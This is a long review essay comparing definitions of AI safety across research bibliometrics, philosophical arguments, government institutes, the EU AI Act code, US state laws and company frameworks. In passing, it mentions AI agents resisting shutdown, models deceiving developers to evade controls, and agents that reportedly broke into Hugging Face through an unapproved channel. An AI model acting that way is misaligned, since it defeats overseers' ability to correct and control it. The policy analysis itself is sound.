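By this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities were far more prominent in research on ethics and bias, which Strauss and colleagues say companies increasingly neglect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

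Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and false answers. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these, which Strauss and colleagues call severe neglect, but the figure for universities was only 6%. The two groups differ from each other much less than either differs from what Strauss and colleagues would like to see.

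Their keywords make both figures uncertain. The search for medical papers used terms such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about patients that contained none of them. The sample also excludes system cards, the long documents in which companies report safety tests of new models. A company may also study privately how its products affect people. Strauss and colleagues suspect that this happens often, because detailed records of harm could be used in court. If so, the 4% would reflect the companies' secrecy as well as their priorities.

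Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology for the pattern, but they don't test either explanation. Commercial incentives alone could account for much of it. A chatbot that follows instructions is easier to sell, so a company has good reason to pay for alignment research even if nobody there worries about extinction. Comparing companies that sell similar products but whose leaders differ in their views on existential risk could help separate the two explanations.

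### One audit, five answers

The table shows which category an audit of a biased hiring tool would fall into in each of the five studies. Each team's definition of safety research largely determines that category, and therefore part of what the team reports about the field.

| Study | What counts as safety research | Where the hiring audit goes | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Mostly papers with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords | Probably left out as too specific | Mostly everyday failures |
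| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | The same papers, plus work from selected labs and individuals | Ethics, if FAccT or AIES published it | Mostly anticipation of future risks |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers with safety keywords that passed a check by a language model | Ethics | Two sides of similar size |
| Ahmed and colleagues | The work of a community concerned with existential risk | Outside the study | A close-knit community with its own forums and funders |
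| Strauss and colleagues | Work that reduces harm or makes models more reliable | Safety, if the tool uses generative AI | Companies focus on alignment and testing, universities more on bias |

Under the Safety Conception, all research to reduce harm from AI is safety research, so someone who accepted it could put most of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers in a single field. The co-authors would be the same, but much of the divide between "safety" and "ethics" would become a divide within safety. Strauss and colleagues' complaint also depends on their definition. They mention an earlier count by Delaney and colleagues that covered only technical work done before a model's release. Such a count can't show a shortage of research on what happens after release.

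### Did a definition cause the separation?

If researchers work mostly with others on their own side, the way people define the field may be one reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundary affects who collaborates with whom.

But the separation began before the 2021 definition. Fairness researchers held a workshop in 2014 and their own conference in 2018, so Hendrycks and colleagues may have described a division of labour that already existed. Roytburg and Miller's sample starts in 2020 and their homophily figures combine all the years, so the figures can't show whether collaboration across the divide fell after 2021.

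Other causes could produce the same network. A lawyer who studies discrimination and an engineer who trains agents have different skills, work in different departments and apply to different funders. They might never write a paper together, however safety is defined. Researchers in computer vision and language processing may be just as separate, even though neither group is accused of defining the other out of its field. If homophily between those two groups were also about 71%, the dispute over definitions would explain little of the separation among safety researchers.

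Changes at conferences offer a better test. Suppose one workshop adopts the 2021 wording in its call for papers and a similar workshop keeps a broader definition. If authors at the first then wrote fewer papers with fairness researchers, while those at the second wrote as many as before, the 2021 definition would be a plausible cause. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a new conference for both groups, where Roytburg and Miller presented their study. They point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. If the organisers merged the tracks and joint papers became more common over the next few years, that would also suggest that how people label the work causes at least some of the separation.

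## Should the field cover every harm from AI or only the worst?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of AI safety would serve researchers best. They use "conceptual engineering", a method in philosophy for working out what a term ought to mean, given what people need it for. They think many AI safety researchers would say their field covers all harms from AI, but in practice treat it as a field about catastrophes.

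According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together. It should also help to reduce the harm AI causes, because the field's boundary affects funding and political advice. They conclude that the Safety Conception, which includes all research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, serves both purposes best.

### What the central projects have in common

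Suppose a philosopher asks whether intelligent agents would have a reason to seek power, and an engineer builds software that detects unusual inputs to a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the two work in the same field because both want to prevent harm from AI, even though their methods have little in common. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosopher, and the Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the engineer's work, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe.

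They add that a focus on catastrophe hides the causes that catastrophes share with other harms. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training data contained such text. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. If AI permanently deprived citizens of political power by undermining democracy, that would be a larger form of a harm that misinformation researchers already study.

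These connections are a good reason for the two kinds of researcher to read each other's work, but a weaker reason to define a single field, because harms with a common cause may need different remedies. Developers may be able to delete bomb-making instructions from the training data, since these consist of specific facts. Hate speech is harder to remove, because a model can compose an insult from ordinary words and people disagree about what counts as hateful. Many harms don't share a cause. People lose jobs to automation when the software works well, while an agent that resists shutdown is malfunctioning.

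A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could say that experiments on present models count as safety research as long as they help prepare for dangerous later ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this requires the extra premise that lessons from present systems will apply to future ones. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that connected its results to future systems would have written a safety paper. In practice, only people who already accept the Catastrophic Conception make that connection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping and expect it to make the field less effective.

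The broad definition has a milder version of this problem, because it also classifies projects by their aim. If two teams run the same experiments on a model's inner workings, one to prevent harm and the other out of curiosity, only the first is doing AI safety research. But the broad definition excludes fewer people, because far more researchers can honestly say that they want to reduce harm than that they are trying to prevent extinction.

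### Three ways to organise the field

To decide which definition would reduce the most harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the AI safety community.

| Scenario | Which projects get priority | Which experts politicians consult |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Those expected to do most to reduce harm of any kind from AI | People who know how to reduce such harm |
| Catastrophic | Those expected to do most to reduce catastrophic harm from future systems | People who know how to reduce catastrophic harm |
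| Engineering | Those expected to do most to reduce harm of any kind, provided they use engineering methods | Engineers who know how to reduce harm |

A cheap and effective way to prevent discrimination automatically loses priority in the Catastrophic Scenario, as does a good proposal for a law in the Engineering Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, and that researchers with broader social expertise may have new ideas about catastrophes too. They worry that companies in the Catastrophic Scenario could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They conclude that the Safe Scenario's way of setting priorities would probably reduce harm the most.

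Some readers may fear that the Safe Scenario would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still come first if it had the most merit, but not automatically. They suspect it doesn't have more merit than other work, though they give no estimates.

They recommend publishing research on social and catastrophic harms in the same places. They want researchers who study toxic output to follow studies of how models work internally, and researchers who study deception by AI to learn from social research on misinformation. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

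The argument for the Safe Scenario depends heavily on how the scenario is described. If a community accurately ranks every project by how much harm it will prevent, then ignoring some projects can't improve the result. But the Safety Conception only determines which projects belong to the field. A broad field could still choose its projects badly, for example by following fashion or doing whatever companies will pay for. A narrow field whose members know their subject well might then prevent more harm. The useful comparison is between broad and narrow fields run by people with ordinary biases and incomplete information.

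The three scenarios also leave out everyone outside the safety community. If that community ignored discrimination, fairness researchers, who have their own funders and conferences, could still work on it. The narrow definition does more harm when politicians or donors take advice on AI only from the safety community.

### A fund that trusts what it can measure

Suppose a fund can make ten grants of $1 million each. Ten applicants want to reduce everyday harms, for example by catching errors in medical models. Trials show fairly accurately that the best project would save 20 lives, the next 18, and so on down to 2. Ten other applicants want to reduce the chance of a rare disaster that would kill a million people. A project that lowers that chance by one in a million would save one life on average.

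Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and reviewers' estimates of the lives a single project would save range from zero to hundreds. The fund wants to rank all twenty projects purely on merit, but it distrusts speculation and uses the lowest estimate. As a result, all ten grants go to projects on everyday harms, which save 110 lives.

If the fund instead reserves $3 million for three disaster projects, it gives up the three weakest everyday projects, which would have saved 12 lives. The reserve is worthwhile if the disaster projects save more than 4 lives each on average. The table shows the total lives saved under several policies, depending on how effective the disaster projects are.

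| Average lives saved by each disaster project | No reserve | $3 million reserve | $7 million reserve | No reserve, but perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 101 | 61 | 110 |
| 5 | 110 | 113 | 89 | 114 |
| 20 | 110 | 158 | 194 | 200 |

When the fund's estimates are perfect, ranking projects on merit is at least as good as any reserve, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would expect. When the fund is cautious, a reserve does much better than ranking on merit if the disaster projects are very good, and worse if they are poor. In the middle row, a small reserve helps slightly, but a large one does harm because the fund must give up some of its strongest everyday projects.

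The table assumes that all the disaster projects are equally good, but the fund would have to choose among them with the same poor information. If one in five would save 20 lives on average and the others none, choosing at random would save an average of 4, and the $3 million reserve would only break even. A fund that was easily swayed by a good story might do worse than choosing at random.

Noisy estimates can also favour the disaster projects. Suppose these projects each save only one life on average, but reviewers estimate 15 for seven of them. A fund that trusted these estimates would choose the three best everyday projects and the seven overrated ones, and would save 61 lives instead of 110. It would do better to reserve money for everyday harms. This mistake is common when people pick from the top of a ranking, because the projects there are often overestimated, and estimates of rare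 events are hard to correct.

Whether catastrophes need reserved funding therefore depends on which mistake funders tend to make. Funders could get some evidence by asking several panels to score the same applications separately. A fund that usually rejected projects on which the panels disagreed widely would probably be too cautious, while one that usually accepted them because of their highest score would probably be too credulous.

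This weakens the claim that work on catastrophes should never get automatic priority, but it doesn't count against a broad definition. Someone who accepts the Safety Conception wants to reduce harm, so they should support a reserve if it would reduce more harm than ranking projects one by one.

### A separate name for the worst outcomes

Another option is to keep "AI safety" broad and give the prevention of extinction its own name. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine 29 research directions and ask how each could help humanity survive and what harm it might do. They focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is relatively concrete and most people agree that it would be bad. They say that leaving out other harms is not a judgement about their importance.

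Critch and Krueger thought that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, but that work on them could still affect humanity's survival. A method that makes self-driving cars safer might also work on far more powerful systems. If it doesn't, it could give people a false sense of security. They classed fairness and accountability as ethics, because such problems often threaten nobody's physical safety, but thought that these could also become matters of survival once AI has enough influence. They compared this to the way badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

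Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, extends "existential safety" to risks as bad as extinction or worse. He argues against using "AI safety" as a synonym because its narrow meaning won't last as more people work on safety, because extinction deserves attention as an issue distinct from car safety, and because people with different concerns can form alliances around safety in general.

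Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose any separate discipline for existential risk. Critch does distinguish existential safety from other research, but more by its goals than by its topics. He rated research areas out of ten for how much they help existential safety and how neglected they were in 2020, and some areas that others regard as ethics scored well.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
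|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models work) | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 |

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. He ranks robustness low because companies that need reliable products will pay for the research anyway, and because progress will mostly let them release products sooner. He ranks fairness higher because it helps make regulation possible. Once researchers have shown how to meet a public demand, a company can't easily claim that doing so is technically impossible.

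The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the low score for robustness in a comment on Critch's essay. Suppose a company is developing a delivery robot and will release it as soon as it fails on only one trip in a thousand. Better research then brings the release forward but leaves the failure rate the same. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, in which case better research would make the released robot more reliable. Critch answered that reliability dominates these decisions. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that public demands on companies can be unjust or ineffective, for example when established firms influence regulators to keep competitors out.

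If Critch is right, a funder who cares only about preventing extinction should often prefer a fairness researcher to a robustness engineer. The 2021 definition of ML safety implies the opposite. On Critch's view, a narrow goal doesn't require a narrow choice of topics, although his scores are one person's opinion.

In *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities*, a guide for newcomers, the AI researcher Sam Bowman (2022) offers a reason to keep the AI safety and AI ethics communities apart. He defines AI safety as preventing civilisation-ending catastrophe, and says it shares a small but significant minority of its questions with its neighbour, AI ethics. He describes ethics researchers as openly left-wing and hostile to large technology companies, and safety researchers as trying to avoid contentious politics and build coalitions.

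Bowman thinks the two groups have different strategies because they face different problems. A law in the United States or the European Union can greatly reduce most present harms, but it can't prevent a global catastrophe if a laboratory elsewhere is doing dangerous work, and it may put the most careful laboratories at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to run separate political campaigns, but less clearly a reason to hold separate conferences, since researchers can discuss the same experiment without agreeing about politics.

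### Does a broad label lose its purpose?

Krueger later described the history of the term in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He says people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 because it also covered things like preventing car crashes, which made their concern look more respectable. The plan partly worked, but the term came to include many people who did not share the original concern. When Krueger joined the British government's AI institute as a research director, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger says people had popularised "existential safety" to fight this dilution.

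Bowman wrote that "AI safety" was the most common name for his field but "extremely vague", and that many projects and funders using it had little to do with catastrophic risk. A donor who gives to "AI safety" to prevent extinction may therefore fund unrelated work.

But dilution doesn't necessarily leave fewer people working on the original problem. Suppose a field has 20 researchers who all study extinction risk, and a broader label attracts 180 more, of whom 30 study it too. The share studying extinction risk falls from 100% to 25%, but the number rises from 20 to 50, even though the original members have lost control of the name. They would have a stronger complaint if some of the first 20 had changed topic, or if money that would have supported their work had gone to the newcomers. We can't tell from Krueger's and Bowman's impressions whether either happened.

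A broad label also exposes the field to opponents of every cause it covers. Krueger thinks the main problem with the term "AI safety" now is that the Trump administration and technology interests have associated it with "wokeness", which lets them dismiss worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. He says that early safety work on racial and gender bias made this easier, though he isn't sure how well the tactic has worked. A narrow label might have avoided this association, but the field would have kept the disreputable image that the broad label was meant to fix.

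Narrow terms can broaden as well. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people invented "alignment" to name the hard technical problem of existential safety, which is how to make an AI system that its users can safely trust. Critch traces the concept in AI research to a 2002 paper that, as far as he knows, had nothing to do with extinction. Either way, the word no longer reliably signals a concern with extinction. One researcher told Krueger that he did "just" alignment, not "that crazy safety stuff". "Existential safety" should keep its meaning better, because the name refers to existence. The term has caught on to some extent, and an academic history, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, uses it as the name of the discipline. Even so, Krueger reports that people again use plain "AI safety" as shorthand for it.

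These complaints assume that AI safety was originally about extinction. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety science, where a system is usually considered safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" has since undergone concept creep, a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child, but now also covers single incidents and adults at work. In AI, "safety" has spread to less severe harms, such as damage to a user's emotional wellbeing, and to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and extinction. On their account, extinction is therefore also a later addition to the meaning of safety.

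Fearnley and Habli cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper but take no side on whether the wider meaning is better overall. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI summit in Britain that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared this to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and for workers who lose their jobs. His comparison works better for an agency, which needs clear legal duties, than for a research field, which can include distinct specialties, as medicine includes surgeons and epidemiologists.

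Fearnley and Habli see value in keeping some distinctions between fields, because they help people assign responsibility, choose methods and organise research. They also warn that equating safety with other good qualities can make it harder to choose benchmarks and let companies present general improvements as safety improvements. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a similar worry about companies under the narrow definition, so neither definition prevents misleading claims by itself.

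A broad meaning of "safety" can also make developers more precise. In several industries, they have to write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Fearnley and Habli suggest that when "safe" could refer to many kinds of harm, developers have to state which harms they considered, how they reduced them and for whom. A hospital could then see that a company had tested a chatbot for wrong doses but not for its effects on lonely patients. This depends on someone insisting on that detail, since a company could otherwise just call the chatbot "safe".

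### What even the broad definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't want AI safety to cover every moral question about AI. They argue that a field containing projects with other aims would have nothing to unify it. They therefore leave out research on how AI could help people flourish, and much of the work on power and legitimacy.

Suppose one company sells a hiring model to almost every employer in a country, and the model makes no mistakes and treats every group fairly. Someone could still ask what gives that company the right to decide who works, even if nobody could point to an applicant the model had harmed.

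Research on "algorithmic recourse" is less clear-cut. A rejected applicant might learn from it that she would have got an interview with two more years of experience. This helps her understand the decision and perhaps challenge it, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone improve the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore think that its main purpose, like that of work on accountability, is not safety, but they accept that one project can belong to more than one discipline.

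They also note that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it has happened. An auditor who counts the women wrongly rejected for jobs relies on both assumptions. A philosopher who argues that no count could show whether the hiring was fair challenges these assumptions, and her work often falls outside the field. If she is right, the audit may fit a definition based on reducing harm less easily than it seems to.

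This makes the advice to combine ethics and safety teams riskier than it sounds. If a company told the combined team only to reduce harm, there might be nobody left to ask about power or justice. The company would have to make those questions an explicit part of the team's job.

Researchers can also cooperate without merging their fields. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety has already expanded in response to its critics to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. It also lists four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other, as identified by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh: radical confrontation, disengagement, "compartmentalized coexistence" and "critical bridging". A fairness researcher and a specialist in existential safety could therefore keep separate field names and funders while working together on something both need, such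 as a way to explain a model's decisions.

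## How do laws, government institutes and companies draw the line?

Legislators have to say which companies owe which duties, and ministers have to say what a public institute will work on. Their definitions are therefore easier to test on a specific case than those of researchers, who can leave the limits of their field vague.

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to calculate each claimant's benefits. The system underpays 20,000 people, most of them from one minority, by $50 a month. After a year, each has lost $600, and together they have lost $12 million. Nobody dies, and few of the claimants notice. Research to prevent this is safety research under the Safety Conception, but most official definitions of the risks that count exclude this kind of harm, for different reasons.

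### Two institutes and their new names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said his department was dealing with those through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias.

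People disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025). Kyle also said the work "won't change", but The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that experts saw a pivot from safety to national security, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, worried about the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence. It argued that advanced models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence can endanger national security.

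The British institute's remit doesn't depend on how many people are harmed. Its new criminal misuse team would cover a criminal who uses AI to defraud one pensioner. The benefits system takes money from 20,000 people but is outside the remit, because the harm comes from bias and nobody is committing a crime. The remit isn't limited to attacks, though, since Kyle also wanted the institute to consider risks that come "from the models themselves".

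The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

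According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre's evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Taken literally, "demonstrable" would include the benefits system's underpayment, because an auditor could demonstrate it from the agency's records, but the examples suggest Lutnick had other risks in mind. Loss of control is harder to classify. It was mostly a forecast when he made the statement, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later demonstrated at least part of it.

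Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the centre as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw its priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both could be partly right, since a centre can keep testing models for dangerous skills while its government loses interest in regulating them.

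The *International AI Safety Report* kept "safety" in its title. Its 2026 edition, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks that emerge as the most advanced systems improve, so a small program that only calculates benefit payments would be outside its scope. But the report also discusses job losses and people's loss of autonomy, which a security institute would have little reason to study.

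### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65), which the European Commission (2025) reprints in its code of practice, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm, for example to people's health or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

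The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. This is the only number in the definition, which doesn't specify a number of deaths or an amount of money.

*Recital 110* in the act's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists a broad range of systemic risks, from major accidents to harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. The code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply, is narrower in effect. Companies that sign it can identify a risk in either of two ways.

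Four risks are automatic. Every signatory has to assess whether its model could:

- help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- escape human control
- enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulate large populations or important decision-makers

For all other risks, the company starts with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must then list what could go wrong, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power. Next, it decides which of these risks are systemic. If it decides that discrimination isn't systemic, the code doesn't require it to analyse that risk further.

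Commentators describe the second route in different ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that companies must always assess the four named risks and are "also expected" to identify others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) starts from the five broad types and presents the four as risks that need particular attention. The difference reflects a dispute during drafting. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act objected that a draft of the code made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final version requires companies to consider such risks but leaves them a lot of discretion over what they conclude.

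The experts who led the drafting defended a narrow scope in a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, because the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find another way to exclude models behind the frontier. Their reading follows the wording of the definition closely, and it means that a harm affecting millions of people is not systemic if an older model could have caused it just as easily.

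The benefits system would probably fail this test. If the agency uses a small program of its own, the code doesn't apply. If agencies in twenty countries instead used the same advanced model to read claimants' letters, and it misunderstood letters from immigrants, the harm would spread at scale and affect fundamental rights. But older models misread letters too, so the model's developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

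The code does cover this second version elsewhere. Signatories have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company would have 15 days to report after learning that its model had led, directly or indirectly, to unlawful discrimination. It might therefore have to report a harm that it never had to analyse beforehand.

European law also covers the benefits system outside its rules on systemic risk. In the text reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the act's aims include a high level of protection for "health, safety, fundamental rights". The act classes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as "high-risk", whatever the size of the model, and gives the developer duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. So the act as a whole is close to the Safety Conception, while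 the chapter of its code with "safety" in the title is closer to the Catastrophic Conception.

### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate "catastrophic risk" and define it in almost the same way. California's law, enacted in September 2025, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's advanced model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people" or to the loss or damage of property worth "more than one billion dollars" (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

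The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

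Under California's SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves both the large harm and one of these three kinds of conduct. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice could therefore kill more than 50 without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the death toll and the kinds of conduct side by side, which could suggest that any one of them is enough.

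The definition also excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. The numbers came partly from negotiation. An earlier draft, which California State Assembly staff summarised, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and referred to damage to "rights in money or property".

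New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and changed it the following March. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition and adds that a fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The version that one chamber had passed uses the same thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

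| | EU act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Smallest harm that counts | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Same | Same |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
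| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test most new models | Company describes how it uses them | Company describes how it uses them | Yearly independent audit |
| In effect from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

In the three states, most duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. None of the laws sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The audits begin in 2028 in the version that one chamber had passed.

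The benefits system's 20,000 claimants lost $12 million, or 1.2% of the billion-dollar legal threshold. Each of them would have to lose more than $50,000 for the total to pass it. A court would also have to treat a year of monthly payments as a single incident, and the system would have to do one of the three things on the list. Underpaying someone by mistake isn't theft, because theft requires intent, so the definition would exclude the system even if it were a hundred times as harmful.

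The definition can also miss events that worry long-term researchers. Companies must report a "critical safety incident", for which the threshold is sometimes much lower than 50 people. Loss of control over a model counts if it injures one person. But the attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, and nothing suggests it caused a billion dollars in damage. It would most likely have to qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That heading excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and it applies only if the company also sees a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that used an unapproved channel during a hacking test meet these conditions. Under the European code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough by itself, and the company must report it within five days.

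### What triggers action inside a company

In SB 53, California's legislature adopted a boundary that companies had already drawn. According to the law's findings, major developers had voluntarily made frontier AI frameworks an industry practice, and the law was meant to make reporting consistent and mandatory. The companies' own categories therefore affect what they must disclose.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and also during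 development for Critical ones.

OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The benefits system does not meet several of these criteria. The harm is too small, biased administration is not new, and the agency can pay the money back. The last criterion would exclude many slow harms even if they were very large. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and into its rules for model behavior and customer use. Its usage policies also restrict automated decisions about essential government services without human review. An agency that let the benefits system decide cases without human review could therefore break OpenAI's terms even though the framework does not track the risk.

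Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined catastrophe similarly, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 the policy's main thresholds concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic dealt with discrimination separately, through its usage policy, how it trained its models and the bias tests it reported when it released them.

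Different harms have a different status inside the same company. A dangerous result on a weapons test can delay a release because a written policy connects the two. Employees who find a bias problem may also delay a release, but they have to persuade a manager because no such policy applies.

The companies' thresholds for harm are also far above the legal ones. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is at least two hundred times California's $1 billion. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion in property would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would not count as severe by OpenAI's measure. A policy written around a company's own definition of severe harm therefore may not cover everything the states require. The company may change its categories, but all three states require it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

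The European code encourages companies to use a similar list. METR wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's third draft. The framework's risk categories are cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same four that every signatory must assess. A company that copied the sample would have no category for the benefits system unless it added one.

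### A public research programme

Governments also draw a boundary when they fund research. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two donors that support work on long-term risk, provided half the money. The programme funded research on systems that learn from data and whose safety can be "ensured with high levels of confidence". The foundation wanted more than good average scores on a fixed test, since these are little guide to how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

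The programme's scope depended on the kind of evidence a researcher would produce, with no minimum number of victims. It excluded work that made systems safer only as a side effect of general improvement, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika had made much the same distinction the year before. A project on the benefits system could plausibly have qualified if it offered a guarantee, such as an upper limit on how often the system underpays any group, even when the mix of claimants changes. An audit that only counted past errors would have been a poor fit.

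This shows that a funder can care about long-term risk without defining safety in terms of catastrophic risk in a grant programme. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, so the programme doesn't show what the foundation would fund now. Awards could run for up to four years, so some projects may still be under way.

### Reasons for a narrow scope, and objections

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such punishment is fair only if the company can tell in advance what the law requires, and a vague duty to prevent "harm" would not make that clear.

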